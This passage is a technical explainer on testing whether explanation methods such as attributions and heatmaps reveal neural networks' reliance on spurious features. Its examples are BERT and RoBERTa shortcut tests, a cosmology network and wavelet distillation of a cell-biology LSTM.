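Ravuru and Srivastava's results also suggest that a model that does well on a check for one task may not do well on a check for another. Without any correction, RoBERTa was right on 74.5% of the HANS pairs and BERT on 52.4%, which suggests that RoBERTa relies much less on shared words. On toxic comments, however, RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy was 55.7%, about three points below BERT's, so the pre-training that helped on HANS did not help with the spurious feature there.

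BERT's own results vary even more. The procedure selected ten patterns, such as "worst" or "superb", from each of two collections of film reviews. Thirteen of the twenty occurred often enough to test, and BERT exploited none of them. On toxic comments, it exploited all ten. Someone who tested BERT only on film reviews might have concluded that it was not prone to shortcuts.

The clean result on film reviews shows only that BERT does not depend on particular words such as "worst". Ravuru and Srivastava expected this result because such words express the sentiment that the task measures. But an edit that removes "worst" and preserves the meaning has to express the same judgement in other words, so the test cannot show that BERT ignores words that express sentiment.

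In these comparisons, the researchers started from the same pre-trained network and trained a separate copy for each task. Each training set has its own correlations, so each round of training can introduce new shortcuts. A hospital that adapts a well-tested knee network to hips would need to test it again.

### Science, where nobody plants a feature

In scientific uses, researchers often compare the explanation with what experts expect instead of planting a feature. The cosmology network mentioned earlier, which estimates the density of matter, learned from simulated maps, so it could have picked up numerical artefacts of the simulation instead of physics. Its estimates would then be unreliable on real observations.

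Singh and colleagues used TRIM to score frequency bands in these maps. The attributions peaked near an angular multipole of 10,000. Higher multipoles correspond to finer patterns on the sky, and 10,000 corresponds to features about one arcminute across, or a thirtieth of the Moon's width. At much lower multipoles, a map contains too few large structures for a reliable estimate, and at much higher ones, the simulation loses detail because its resolution is limited. The peak lies between these ranges, at a scale that seems to match galaxy clusters.

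This check would have given cosmologists good reason to suspect an artefact if the attributions had peaked beyond the simulation's resolution limit. It would have missed an artefact at the same scale as galaxy clusters, just as a check of where a model looks can miss its reliance on a chest drain in the region where a radiologist expects a pneumothorax. The peak was also less pronounced for universes with less matter. Singh and colleagues infer that the network then uses another source of information that is not tied to one scale. Experts have no clear expectation for that source, so it could be physics or an artefact. Running the network on maps from a different simulation program would be a stronger test, because the artefacts would probably differ.

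The second case concerns how cells take in material. A small pit coated with the protein clathrin forms in the cell's membrane, and a second protein, auxilin, arrives only if the pit closes. The researchers trained an LSTM to predict the auxilin signal from 40 measurements of clathrin's brightness. Biologists looked at CD scores for such a network and found that it used reasonable features, such as peak brightness and how long the signal lasted.

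The researchers then replaced the network with a much simpler model. A wavelet is a short wave pattern that can be stretched and shifted along a signal to measure where the signal resembles it. The method in *Adaptive wavelet distillation from neural networks through interpretations* learns the wavelet's shape by minimising

reconstruction error + wavelet penalty + γ × Σ | attribution of each wavelet coefficient |

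The first term preserves the information in the signal, and the second keeps the pattern a valid wavelet and the description short. The third, weighted by γ, favours a shape for which a few coefficients account for most of the evidence the network uses. The final model is a linear formula with 30 inputs, which are the six largest coefficients at each of five scales.

| Model | Share of variation explained (R²) |
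|---|---|
| Standard wavelet | 0.197 |
| Learned wavelet, without attributions | 0.231 |
| LSTM | 0.237 |
| Learned wavelet, with attributions | 10% above the LSTM, or about 0.26 |

The simple model predicted better than the network it came from and ran more than 200 times faster. The rise from 0.231 to about 0.26 suggests that the attributions contained information that helped prediction. The learned wavelet responds to a large build-up of clathrin followed by a sharp drop, which fits what biologists know about how the coat forms and breaks down. In cosmology, a model built the same way had an error 11% lower than the network's.

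Neither gain rules out a spurious feature. The researchers split the cell data at random, so a quirk of the imaging could improve predictions on both the training and test signals. The cosmology training and test maps likewise came from the same set of simulations. A simple model can also contain a shortcut from the network whose attributions shaped it, although a shortcut is easier to notice in one wavelet than in a large network. All the models in the table leave about three quarters of the variation in auxilin unexplained, so they also fail to capture much of the process.

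The same researchers tested the method on simulated signals with a known wavelet and recovered it almost exactly. But they chose the method's settings by how close the result came to that wavelet, which nobody could do with real cells.

Experts can spot a feature that is clearly out of place, such as the copyright tag in the photographs of horses. When a feature is less obvious, people can often find a reason for it afterwards. For a network trained on film reviews, the most negative single words by CD score were "nowhere", "grotesque" and "sleep". Singh and colleagues count all three as negative. "Sleep" makes sense if reviewers use it for dull films, but the list would look the same if the network had learned the word from a few bad reviews of one film about insomnia. Experts' agreement with the results would be more informative if they wrote down beforehand which results would make them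 reject the model.

### What has to match between the test and its use

A test result is most likely to carry over when someone uses the method under conditions similar to those in the test. The results so far suggest that five conditions can change the outcome.

| Condition | Example of a result that changed |
|---|---|
| Kind of feature | Gradient × input on an LSTM, full film reviews: precision 1.00 for a single word, 0.35 for a word in context |
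| Strength of the feature | A watermark on horse and zebra images: accuracy changed by 3.6% when a quarter of the training images had it, and by up to 50% at higher shares |
| Data | Gradient × input on an LSTM, word in context: precision 0.76 on single sentences, 0.35 on full reviews |
| Architecture | Length of the gradient, word in context, single sentences: precision 0.50 on an LSTM, 0.99 on BERT |
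| Class | Shuffled labels in an object detector: large changes in the heatmaps for a chain, smaller ones for some other objects |

The strength of a feature is especially important because planted features usually track the label more closely than natural ones do. The made-up words determined the label in every text where a complete shortcut appeared, and every happy recording had a cough. A natural feature, such as a hospital tag, might appear on 70% of the arthritic knees and 40% of the healthy ones. A network would probably rely on that tag less, and the tag would be harder to find in an explanation.

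To choose a heatmap method for the knee network, the engineer could run her own test. Using her hospital's radiographs and the same network design, she would plant a tag about as large and as predictive as the tags she expects, then train some models on images with the tag and some on images without it. She would then compare their heatmaps for the arthritis class. The result would apply to tags but not to blur, which would need a separate test. She cannot design a test for a feature she has not thought of, but she can plant several kinds of feature and see which ones the method misses.
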